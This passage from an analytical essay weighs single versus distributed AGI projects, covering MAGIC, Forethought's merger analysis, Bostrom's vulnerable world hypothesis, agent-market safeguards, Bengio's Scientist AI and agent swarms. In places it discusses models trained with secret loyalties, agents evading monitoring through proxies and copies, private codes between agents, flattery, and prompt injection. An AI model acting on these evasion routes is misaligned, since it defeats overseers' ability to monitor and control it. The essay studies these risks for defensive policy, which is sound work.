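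The most complete version of this idea is a single project for the whole world. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would enforce it because they already track large training runs. Companies could still build narrow AI.

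The ban looked practical partly because computing power was already concentrated. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. So the concentration that Carvalho fears also makes AI easier to regulate.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which a company in a race could hardly do. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same plan and argues that it would put the development of dangerous AI under democratic oversight.

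Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on computing power would have to fall as developers learned to build capable models with less of it. They also acknowledge that a single facility might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches, so they consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They leave aside whether countries would agree to the ban.

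MAGIC would centralise development but divide formal control among many countries, so no one person would be in charge on paper. Those countries might still lose control in practice. The facility would have isolated computers, researchers who each see only part of the work, and secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. These measures would make a model harder to steal, but they would also make it easier to hide that the model was secretly loyal to someone, because fewer people could see the whole project or warn anyone outside. If the ban on building comparable models elsewhere worked, no other laboratory would have one that could help it resist.

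### Forethought's comparison

A less extreme plan would merge only the Western projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the effects of doing so.

| Factor | How one project could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing between Western projects** | It would have no Western competitor | Its own teams might race, and regulation could slow several projects down anyway |
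| **Racing with China** | Pooled chips could increase the US lead and leave more time to pause | China might centralise too, or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan |
| **Concentration of power** | Designers could include checks and let many companies sell access | Those checks would be easier to abandon than real competition |
| **Security** | There would be fewer systems to protect and more money for each | Attackers would try harder and might start earlier |

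The first factor favours a merger, but perhaps by less than it seems. Competitors have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merger would remove those incentives as well as the pressure to cut corners.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A larger US lead would help only if the US used it to slow down at the right moment. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause just before winning. The merged project could also be slower, with more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas.

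Forethought considers concentration of power the most serious problem. The merged project would have more resources than any company had before, and no Western competitor with the skill to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would be further behind. It would work closely with the US government, whereas several companies would be more likely to remain separate centres of power.

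Merging AI projects into one could improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and would probably get the government's best protection. But a very large project could have more staff and buildings to attack than several small ones combined, and the government could choose to protect several projects. Forethought thinks a merger would make theft harder in general, but is less sure that it would stop China, which would have the resources and a stronger motive to steal from a single project.

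Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because a merger would concentrate power. It doesn't expect a merger to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much, and it hasn't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its own checks once it was powerful enough.

It also lists ways this guess could be wrong. Securing several projects might be impossible, regulation might fail to slow them down, or China might be unable to keep up. The guess also depends on how likely someone thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10% and says many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project, if having a single project made a pause more likely.

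The note is rough, and it shouldn't count as independent support for *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the same research group published a few months later. It is still useful because it separates effects that people often combine. It also gives reasons to think that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, one central project could train and test models but have to share them with competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

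Some people expect AI projects to be forced to merge because training costs keep rising. Forethought replies that if the revenue from general AI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still make a profit. The large cash deficits of 2026 make this less reassuring, although companies often spend heavily before revenue arrives. Even if costs forced most projects out, two or three could remain.

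### If one person is enough

Keeping power spread out can be dangerous if that power is the ability to destroy a city. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

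To show what one might be like, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If they had needed only household materials, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and just a few people could have destroyed many cities.

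Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

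The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that one person in ten million would use such a weapon. If 100 million people could make it, the expected number of users would be about ten, compared with 0.0001 if only 1,000 people could make it. The second figure is too low, because people who want dangerous technology may try to join the thousand, but even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be 0.1.

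Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, applies the idea to general AI and worries that many people might be able to build an unsafe version before anyone can build a safe one. Large organisations make most of the progress, but smaller teams soon reproduce it with far fewer resources, and AI researchers habitually share their work. She also doubts that the large organisations could protect their software from a determined thief.

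Supporters of wide access reply that it helps defenders too. A model that can find a flaw in a program can also help someone repair it, and far more people want to protect hospitals than attack them. If only a few companies have the best AI, everyone else depends on them for protection.

This reply works well for some threats. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of customers. Protection against a new disease takes longer, because people have to make, test and distribute a vaccine. For nuclear explosions there may be no affordable protection, and Bostrom says a world in that position would stay vulnerable unless the technology was lost. Giving everyone the same AI doesn't help if attack is easier than defence in the physical world. Bergal mentions a version of this problem in which safe general AI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe kind that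 follows.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill first, and open models gain it about four months later, the closed model's developer can warn defenders and give them early access. Four months is enough to fix many programs, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital or vaccinate a country against a new disease. Defenders have less time if the developer is slow to notice the skill, and none if someone steals the model right away.

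Bostrom thinks that a general defence against black balls would need very widespread surveillance and much stronger global government. Both would be ideal tools for seizing power, so reducing this danger can make a coup more likely. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that researchers wouldn't need their own machines. People could similarly keep general AI widely available while restricting the materials or skills that a particular attack needs. That works best when the dangerous step is easy to separate from ordinary uses.

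### Whoever runs the market

Power could still become concentrated in an open market of agents, even though such a market seems to avoid a choice between one powerful project and no control at all. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose needs some central infrastructure to enforce its rules, and they acknowledge that someone could capture that infrastructure. This could be a powerful group of people or a patchwork AGI that had emerged in the market itself.

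Each central power has a good purpose and an obvious abuse.

| Central power | Why the market would need it | How a captor could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **A directory of agents and their owners** | To trace harm to a person or company | Remove a rival's agents from the market |
| **The right to freeze or seize deposits** | To punish agents that break the rules | Ruin competitors financially |
| **A switch that halts trading** | To stop a failure from spreading | Stop everyone else's agents and keep its own running |
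| **Secret triggers for intervention** | To prevent agents from staying just below a known limit | Punish opponents selectively without an obvious breach of the rules |

Tomašev and colleagues would hide some monitoring rules from the market's members because capable agents would otherwise learn to evade them. But a company that doesn't know the rules can't easily tell whether the market's operators are applying them fairly.

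Someone trying to seize a market of a million agents might only need to control the directory of agents and the switch that halts them. In that respect, a well-governed market could be easier to seize than a badly governed one in which nobody can halt anything. But the owner of a single general system already controls it, so this is a reason to doubt how much a market would spread power rather than a reason to prefer one system.

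Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to be able to investigate the market and intervene. They also propose monitoring for any owner or group of agents that gathers too much power or computing capacity, and taxing excessive accumulation. These measures are sensible, but Tomašev and colleagues don't explain who would restrain the overseers.

Dividing the overseers' powers would help. Suppose the market has five oversight bodies, each with a 10% chance of being corrupted, and three must agree to expel an owner. If the bodies are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupted is a little under 1%, compared with 10% for a single overseer. If one government appoints all five, or all five rely on the same AI for advice, the chance could be close to 10%.

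Requiring three bodies to agree would also slow an emergency stop. The market could let any one body halt trading for an hour but require three to extend the halt or expel an owner. A corrupt body could then disrupt trading for only an hour, and a slow majority couldn't delay an emergency stop.

### When do many holders restrain one another?

The case for spreading control depends on holders of powerful AI being able and willing to stop each other. Researchers could test the ability first. They could train a model to secretly favour one person, then have auditors from the model's developer and from its competitors look for the loyalty, with the same budget and access. If competitors often found what the developer's staff missed, and adding more competitors kept helping, having several developers would provide real protection against secret loyalties. If all the auditors missed the same loyalties,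 having more developers would add little protection.

Willingness is harder to test. In a simulated political crisis, teams of people could control AI systems and decide whether to report a plot, resist it, ignore it or join it. Researchers would vary the number of teams and the size of the leader's advantage, while keeping the total computing power the same. They should offer some teams a share of the plotter's gains, because teams that are easily bribed are a weak check on power.

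Rulers who fear their own armies have often kept a second armed force to guard against the first. Historians could compare these states with others by how many coups they suffered, how many succeeded and how many turned into civil wars. Fewer successful coups would support the idea that rivals restrain each other, while more civil wars would show the harm that this kind of restraint can do. Soldiers are people who can refuse orders, so the comparison would be less informative about armies made mostly of AI.

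In the meantime, governments could watch what companies do. It would be a good sign if competitors exposed each other's serious failures before outsiders did, if customers could switch to another model within days, and if the leading company kept selling its best systems. If the leader began keeping those systems for itself, or its rivals came to depend on it for chips or models, governments could no longer judge how widely power was spread by counting companies.

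## Should safety advocates push for distributed designs?

Safety advocates who think many agents are safer than one general system still have to decide whether to campaign for them. Advocates have limited money and influence, and developers mostly choose designs for their own reasons. Helping agents work together also makes them more powerful, so a campaign could support the safer design and still do harm.

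### When a campaign is worth running

The decision depends on how far a campaign would change the path developers take, how much safer the favoured path is, and how much the work speeds up AI. Faster progress matters because it leaves people less time to prepare. As a rough formula,

change in risk = (m × k) − (s × d)

Here s is how much the campaign raises the chance of a distributed system, and d is how much lower the risk of catastrophe would be with one. The campaign also makes general AI arrive m months sooner, and each lost month adds a risk of k.

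The following numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a single system and 6% with a distributed one, so d is 4 percentage points. Suppose also that each lost month adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk on either path.

| | Shift towards distribution (s) | How much safer distribution is (d) | Months lost (m) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First campaign** | 5 points | 4 points | 2 | Down 0.10 points |
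| **Developers barely listen** | 1 point | 4 points | 2 | Up 0.06 points |
| **The paths are nearly as safe** | 5 points | 1 point | 2 | Up 0.05 points |
| **The work speeds up AI more** | 5 points | 4 points | 6 | Up 0.10 points |
| **Distribution is more dangerous** | 5 points | −4 points | 2 | Up 0.30 points |

The first campaign is worth running, but changing any one of its numbers can make it harmful.

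An advocate may not know which path is safer. Suppose distribution has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 4 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 4. On average it lowers the risk by only 0.8 points, so the first campaign would add more risk (0.10 points) than it removed (0.04 points). Finding out which path is safer and then supporting it would be much better, as long as developers hadn't already settled on a design.

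The size of the shift also depends on who is pushing for it. A campaigner may change the odds that the industry adopts distributed designs by a fraction of a percentage point. An engineer who designs a hospital's AI system can choose a distributed design for that hospital, and doing so adds almost nothing to AI progress. It is therefore easier to justify advising designers and buyers to choose distributed designs than campaigning publicly for them.

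Drexler recommends structured services over unitary agents, arguing that bounded tasks give an AI little reason to seek power. He also predicts that AI is already heading toward services, and the more accurate that forecast is, the less a campaign for them can add. In 2023 he wrote that technology suited to general agents would keep helping people build focused services, and that powerful services would make harmful AI easier to build. If so, it is hard to speed up either services or general agents without speeding up the other.

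### An economy inside a sandbox

In software, a sandbox is a closed space where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can't be completely closed, because it is useful only if its work reaches people. Its "permeability" is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people would have to put safeguards in place beforehand.

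Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for such an economy. The first is the design of the market, which should make agents pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing notes makes searches slower and less accurate for other agents, while losing little itself. The market could compare each new note with verified ones and charge a high fee for a note that is 95% redundant. The fee could discourage useful repetition, such as a second agent independently confirming a finding, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to depend on the context.

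The second layer is a minimum safety standard for each agent, which includes being easy to stop. Stopping an agent is harder if it can hire others. If it hires three agents and each of those hires three more, switching off the first leaves 12 running. The market would have to track every task that an agent delegates, so that an overseer could stop all of the work. Overseers would also need a safe way to restart the work after a false alarm.

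The third layer is monitoring, which includes mapping agents' interactions to find groups that keep working together, especially those that are also gathering resources. But owners can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can work through proxies, so a group could stay together while the identities on the map kept changing.

Regulation is the fourth layer. One option is a "regulatory market", in which government-licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify that agents meet public safety goals. This could bring in more expertise than a government has. However, auditors might win customers by being lenient, so they would still need oversight themselves.

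Tomašev and colleagues expect these layers to work well together only if they mostly fail for different reasons, which is less likely if one AI model does the checking in several layers. Many of the measures also don't fully exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes of narrow markets that people can easily control.

Safety checks also put careful agents at a disadvantage against cheaper ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful sellers charge more. That works when customers bear the losses from an accident, but they have little reason to pay extra when strangers bear the risk. Owners could also take their agents to a market with no fees or checks, unless the law prohibited it.

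Someone can support a sandbox without preferring many agents to one system. Tomašev and colleagues say that research on keeping interacting agents safe is crucial whichever form general AI takes first. But a sandbox could also speed up the development it is meant to make safe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if common standards make it almost free to connect agents, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. Reliable identities and automatic contracts would also make trade between agents easier, so an advocate who helps build these tools should consider how many months of work they might save developers.

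### A scientist with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a safety plan that doesn't depend on the number of AIs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have few ways to act and no goals of its own.

One part of the system would propose theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For example, if asked whether a drug damages the liver, it would return a probability rather than try to get the drug approved.

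The system would also learn from text differently. A language model trained on the sentence "this drug is safe" from an advertisement learns to write similar sentences. Scientist AI would record that a company had made the claim, and infer from all the evidence whether the drug is safe. It could then learn about lies and ambitions without copying them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A predictor rewarded for pleasing its users might learn to flatter them, but under this rule it would not be rewarded for flattering anyone or for making a prediction come true.

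The same predictor can act as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the odds of harm (the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) with and without the answer. The system withholds the answer if the natural logarithms of these odds differ by more than a set threshold. For example, if answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference would be about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. The predictor could check other AIs' proposed actions in a similar way.

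Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster. Few possible predictors do this, and training doesn't favour them. As a simplified example, if a disaster required 20 particular false answers, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. It would be far higher if something in training pushed the answers in the same direction, so the safety argument depends heavily on never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers.

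The proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The proof's standard for harm is what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, so it doesn't help with a danger that the data fails to reveal. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but they don't give a finished method for it. Their earlier paper proposes adapting an existing model as a guardrail in the short term, with weaker assurances.

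Scientist AI could also become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it how to reach a goal, carried out its answer and reported what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want technical, security and legal measures to prevent it. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is itself researching agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). These would put the power to act in separate, auditable code and use the predictor as a check.

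For an advocate, the main attraction of this plan is that a guardrail could check either a single general agent or every agent in a market. In a market, though, it would need enough information to detect when individually harmless actions add up to something dangerous. If every agent used the same guardrail, its mistakes would also affect all of them.

The plan also doesn't settle who should have power. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", so he doesn't think a technical solution is enough.

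### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Drexler's services and Bengio's predictor both depend on people keeping AI in a limited role. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern argued that competition would push people to give AI more freedom.

One reason is that the faster an AI works, the larger the share of time its owner saves by removing people. Suppose a job takes nine hours of AI work and one hour of human approval. Skipping the approval saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, and skipping the approval saves 92% of the time.

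Human review may also stop adding much, and a reviewer who can't find the AI's errors may eventually do more harm than good. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first people chose most of the moves, but according to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, as a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

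This second argument is weaker as an objection to Drexler. Many of the choices Gwern describes happen during training or inside a single computation, and a system can make them without long-range goals in the world. The Go program AlphaGo, one of Gwern's examples, became superhuman by playing against itself, but it acted only on a Go board. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a predictor could help design good experiments without being an agent. It is not yet clear whether such a predictor could keep up with a system that runs its own experiments.

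The argument about speed is harder to answer. Bengio himself told Fortune that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end such a race, and hope countries will find it easier to agree if they can get most of AI's benefits more safely. Even a delay would be useful if people used it to prepare.

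In the invented example, suppose a fifth of the remaining services turn into general agents each year, and the main danger comes after five years. About a third would still be services by then (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The first campaign's benefit would fall from 0.20 points to about 0.07, which is less than the 0.10 points of risk it adds.

Gwern's argument is about giving AIs narrow roles, though, and doesn't settle how many AIs there will be. Owners under this pressure could just as easily end up with thousands of general agents as with one.

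### Swarms that needed no campaign

Laboratories already build teams of agents because teams get more done, but training models together was very difficult. In June 2025, Noam Brown compared the AIs of the time to cavemen because each worked alone. According to Understanding AI, he later explained that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown mostly credits more capable models for the eventual success, and he hasn't explained what else changed.

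Running a swarm of agents gives developers another way to turn computing power into results, in addition to letting a model reason for longer, which came earlier. Most of the benefit may come from a fairly small team. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten.

Even a swarm that only saves time can lead to more capable AI, because agents that run experiments faster help a laboratory build its next model sooner. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he hasn't ruled out three times. At that rate, a year of research would take four months. In the invented example, the eight lost months would add 0.40 points of risk. If advocates' work caused half of that speedup, the added risk would cancel the entire benefit of the first campaign.

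Safety advocates would probably not be responsible for much of the use of distributed designs, since OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem without their encouragement. But if laboratories would build swarms anyway, campaigning for swarms also does little good. It could even do some harm by helping companies present a design they chose for performance as a safety measure.

These swarms also lack most of what Drexler wants. They can be copies of one general model, under one owner, with broad goals and private messages. A campaign that asked only for more agents could succeed and still produce swarms like these.

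### Asking for properties instead of numbers

A middle position is to campaign for the properties that would make a distributed system safer, and leave the number of agents to developers.

| Property | What advocates could ask for | What it might cost | Could a single general system have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlike models** | A checker of different origin for dangerous actions | Slower work, and sometimes worse results | Yes, if an outside model checks it |
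| **Narrow permissions** | Access to only what a task needs, for only as long as it lasts | Delays when a task changes | Yes |
| **Readable messages** | Regular tests for private codes | Some speed or performance | Partly, if its written reasoning stays readable |
| **Independent owners** | Several suppliers for critical services, and an easy way to switch | Slower emergency decisions, and more people with access | Yes, if independent owners run their own copies |

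Narrow permissions look like the easiest measure for safety advocates to win. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent registers for a role, such as data analyst, and the market gives it only the tools and data that role needs. They also cite CaMeL, a system in which a separate program controls where information can go. If an attacker tricks the model into trying to send private files to a stranger, that program can still block the transfer. Both methods would have limited some of the damage agents did in 2026, and neither requires anyone to know a model's goals.

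Independent ownership is the hardest to win, because it would reduce the power of the companies that advocates need to persuade. Large customers may have more influence here than campaigners. For example, a government that buys AI for its hospitals can require two suppliers and test whether it can switch between them.

The properties that make a distributed design safer can conflict. Independent owners may refuse to let anyone read their agents' messages because they contain trade secrets, and using different models gives inspectors more models to understand. Companies can also meet a requirement only on paper, for example by buying a checker from a supplier that secretly relies on the main model. Advocates would therefore need to ask for tests as well as rules. A checker could be tested on how often it catches dangerous errors that the main model misses.

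A developer could build most of these properties into either a single system or a swarm, so advocates who disagree about the number of agents can still work together on them. This also makes the campaign depend less on correctly judging which design is safer.

### What helps on either path, and what trades one risk for another

Some measures are useful whichever form general AI takes. A single system can start many processes, so its overseers, like those of a market of agents, need a switch that stops all of them. Limits on permissions and spending help in both cases, as do logs that agents can't alter. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest incident databases open only to approved overseers and monitoring systems, so that investigators can learn from failures without teaching attackers how to repeat them. An honest guardrail would also be valuable for either design, if LawZero or anyone else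 can build one.

Such measures can do more good than changing the path. If the two paths in the invented example are equally likely, the average risk is 8%. A measure that cut the risk on both by a twentieth would remove 0.4 percentage points, four times the net benefit of the first campaign, and nobody would need to know which path is safer. Advocates would still have to subtract the risk added by any speedup, because a reliable guardrail could make companies willing to release more powerful agents sooner.

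Other measures lower one risk by raising another.

| Measure | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| **Give more independent owners powerful AI** | One person or company takes control | Someone uses a dangerous ability |
| **Merge several projects into one** | Competitors cut corners on safety | Whoever runs the project becomes too powerful |
| **Create a common standard for connecting agents** | Agents use channels that overseers can't read | The network grows faster than its safeguards |
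| **Give a market a central switch** | A failure spreads before anyone stops it | Someone captures the switch |
| **Require human approval for more actions** | An agent does serious damage at once | Owners move to less careful suppliers |

Which trade-off is worthwhile depends on which catastrophe an advocate thinks is more likely. Someone who mainly fears an engineered disease may reasonably want laws that limit the most capable models to a few people, while someone who mainly fears a coup may reasonably want laws that give many people access.

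When the evidence is this uncertain, reversible measures make more sense. A government can test a market's central switch for a year and then remove it, or require a second supplier and later drop the rule. A merger is harder to undo once the merged project is powerful enough to resist, and no one can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.
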